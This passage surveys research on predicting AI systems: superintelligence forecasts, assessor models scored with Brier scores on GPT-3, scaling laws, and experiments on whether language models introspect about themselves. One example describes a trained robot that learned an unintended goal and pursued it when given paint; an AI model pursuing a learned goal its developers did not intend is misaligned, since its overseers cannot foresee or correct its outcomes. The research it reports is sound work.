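In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas, and 13 did so (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Yampolskiy quotes two who thought that a good deal would remain predictable. Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several superintelligences competed, we might predict some of their behaviour from economics, and that we might predict much more if we knew the values of the people who would build them, because a very powerful agent will tend to make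 the world fit its values.

The physicist Michael Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to say that we couldn't make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. A prediction doesn't have to be certain to be useful, and we can use physics to rule out some futures. For example, no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, however intelligent it is.

Nielsen's exclusions seem safer than Bostrom's forecasts because they depend only on the laws of physics, while Bostrom's forecasts depend on what superintelligences will want. Ruth can predict that Deep Blue will try to win because its programmers built it to do so. Developers train modern AI systems instead, and may not know which goal a system has learned. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its developers may think that it has learned to solve mazes, but when someone gives it red paint, it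 paints the ground. Both goals led to the same behaviour during training, so the developers mistook one for the other and were wrong about the outcome as well as the steps.

### Forecasting success instead of behaviour

People who use an AI system often don't need to know exactly what it will do. Passengers in a self-driving car want to know if they will arrive safely, and can leave the choice of lane to the car. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) therefore focuses on predicting whether the result will be correct, safe or otherwise good enough.

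The paper measures unpredictability much as Xu and colleagues measure uncertainty, but gives the family of predictors a limited budget of computing power, data or other resources. With the *Brier score*, one of the possible penalties, a predictor that gives success a probability p receives

(p − v)²,

where v is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails.

The paper illustrates this with six self-driving cars that each score 62.5% on average. One has trouble on winding roads, another in fog, and two more in both conditions, while the last two show no simple pattern. Someone who knows only how winding the road is can predict how the first car will perform, but predicting the second requires knowing the weather. A car that failed on every trip would be the most predictable, so predictability is useful only together with good performance.

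The predictor can be a person, the AI system itself or a separate model trained on the system's record of successes and failures, which researchers call an *assessor*. In 2022 Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared the last two on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, which they used to tidy up data. Their assessor was a small statistical model that received a description of the task and of the version of GPT-3. For comparison, they used GPT-3's own confidence in its answers. These are the Brier scores, with the score for always forecasting a version's average success rate added:

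| Size of GPT-3 (parameters) | Correct answers | Average rate | Assessor | GPT-3 itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 52.4% | 0.249 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| 1.3 billion | 58.0% | 0.244 | 0.141 | 0.116 |
| 6.7 billion | 62.5% | 0.234 | 0.130 | 0.108 |
| 175 billion | 68.9% | 0.214 | 0.125 | 0.096 |

GPT-3 was the better predictor in every case, but the assessor could make its forecast without running GPT-3. When the researchers rejected every task to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. GPT-3 answered 69.2% of the remaining tasks correctly, compared with 55.2% of all tasks.

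The assessor also did about as well with the largest version as with the smallest, though the largest had 500 times as many parameters. In both cases it removed about 42% of the average-rate penalty. So success on these tasks didn't follow Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between an agent and its predictor. The rule may still hold for an agent's exact actions.

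Developers can forecast an even broader target, the average error of a language model, before they train it. They use *scaling laws*, which relate the error to the model's size, the amount of data and the computing power. These forecasts extrapolate from earlier models, so a new way of training could make them wrong. Developers also can't use them to predict what the model will write.

People have been less successful. In a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, people's ratings of a question's difficulty were a good guide to whether language models would answer it correctly, but people made poor use of this when they had to spot the models' mistakes. A model's own confidence can also become less reliable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that further training on human preferences significantly damaged the calibration of some language models.

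### Do models predict themselves best?

A model might have an advantage in predicting itself because it has access to its own internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the *privileged access hypothesis*. People seem to have such access to some of their own states. For example, Ruth knows that she is hungry without observing herself, while her friends have to work it out from what she says and does.

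Felix Binder and colleagues trained a language model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model to predict the first, using data on the first model's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, which suggests that the first model used information the second didn't have.

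But the first model may have done better only because the two models were different. People can often predict their identical twin's answers better than a stranger's, without any access to the twin's mind. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore compares each model with another that has almost the same knowledge. Without training the models for the task, the researchers asked them questions about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and checked the answers against the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to the other models.

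*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at predicting themselves than other models. It attributes this to learned concepts that a model uses both to act and to predict its own actions. On this view, a model can predict itself well without observing its own thinking.

Other experiments concerned *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan had reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether this required inside knowledge. Four models judged whether sentences, some their own and some from the other models, were written at a low temperature (0.5 or less) or a high one (1.5 or more).

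*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the models judged their own sampling temperature no better than other models'. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that their answers followed the style of the text rather than the actual temperature. A rambling sentence full of odd words suggests a high temperature to any reader.

The paper with the temperature experiments also proposes a stricter test of privileged access. A model must predict itself more reliably than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Binder's model beat one particular rival, which isn't enough to pass this test.

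*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) looked for methods of this kind that need little computation in several experiments on models' reports about themselves. It used a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up weighted numbers. The probe received only the numbers that represent the prompt's words before the model starts to process them, so it had no information about the model's later calculations, but it did as well as the model itself.
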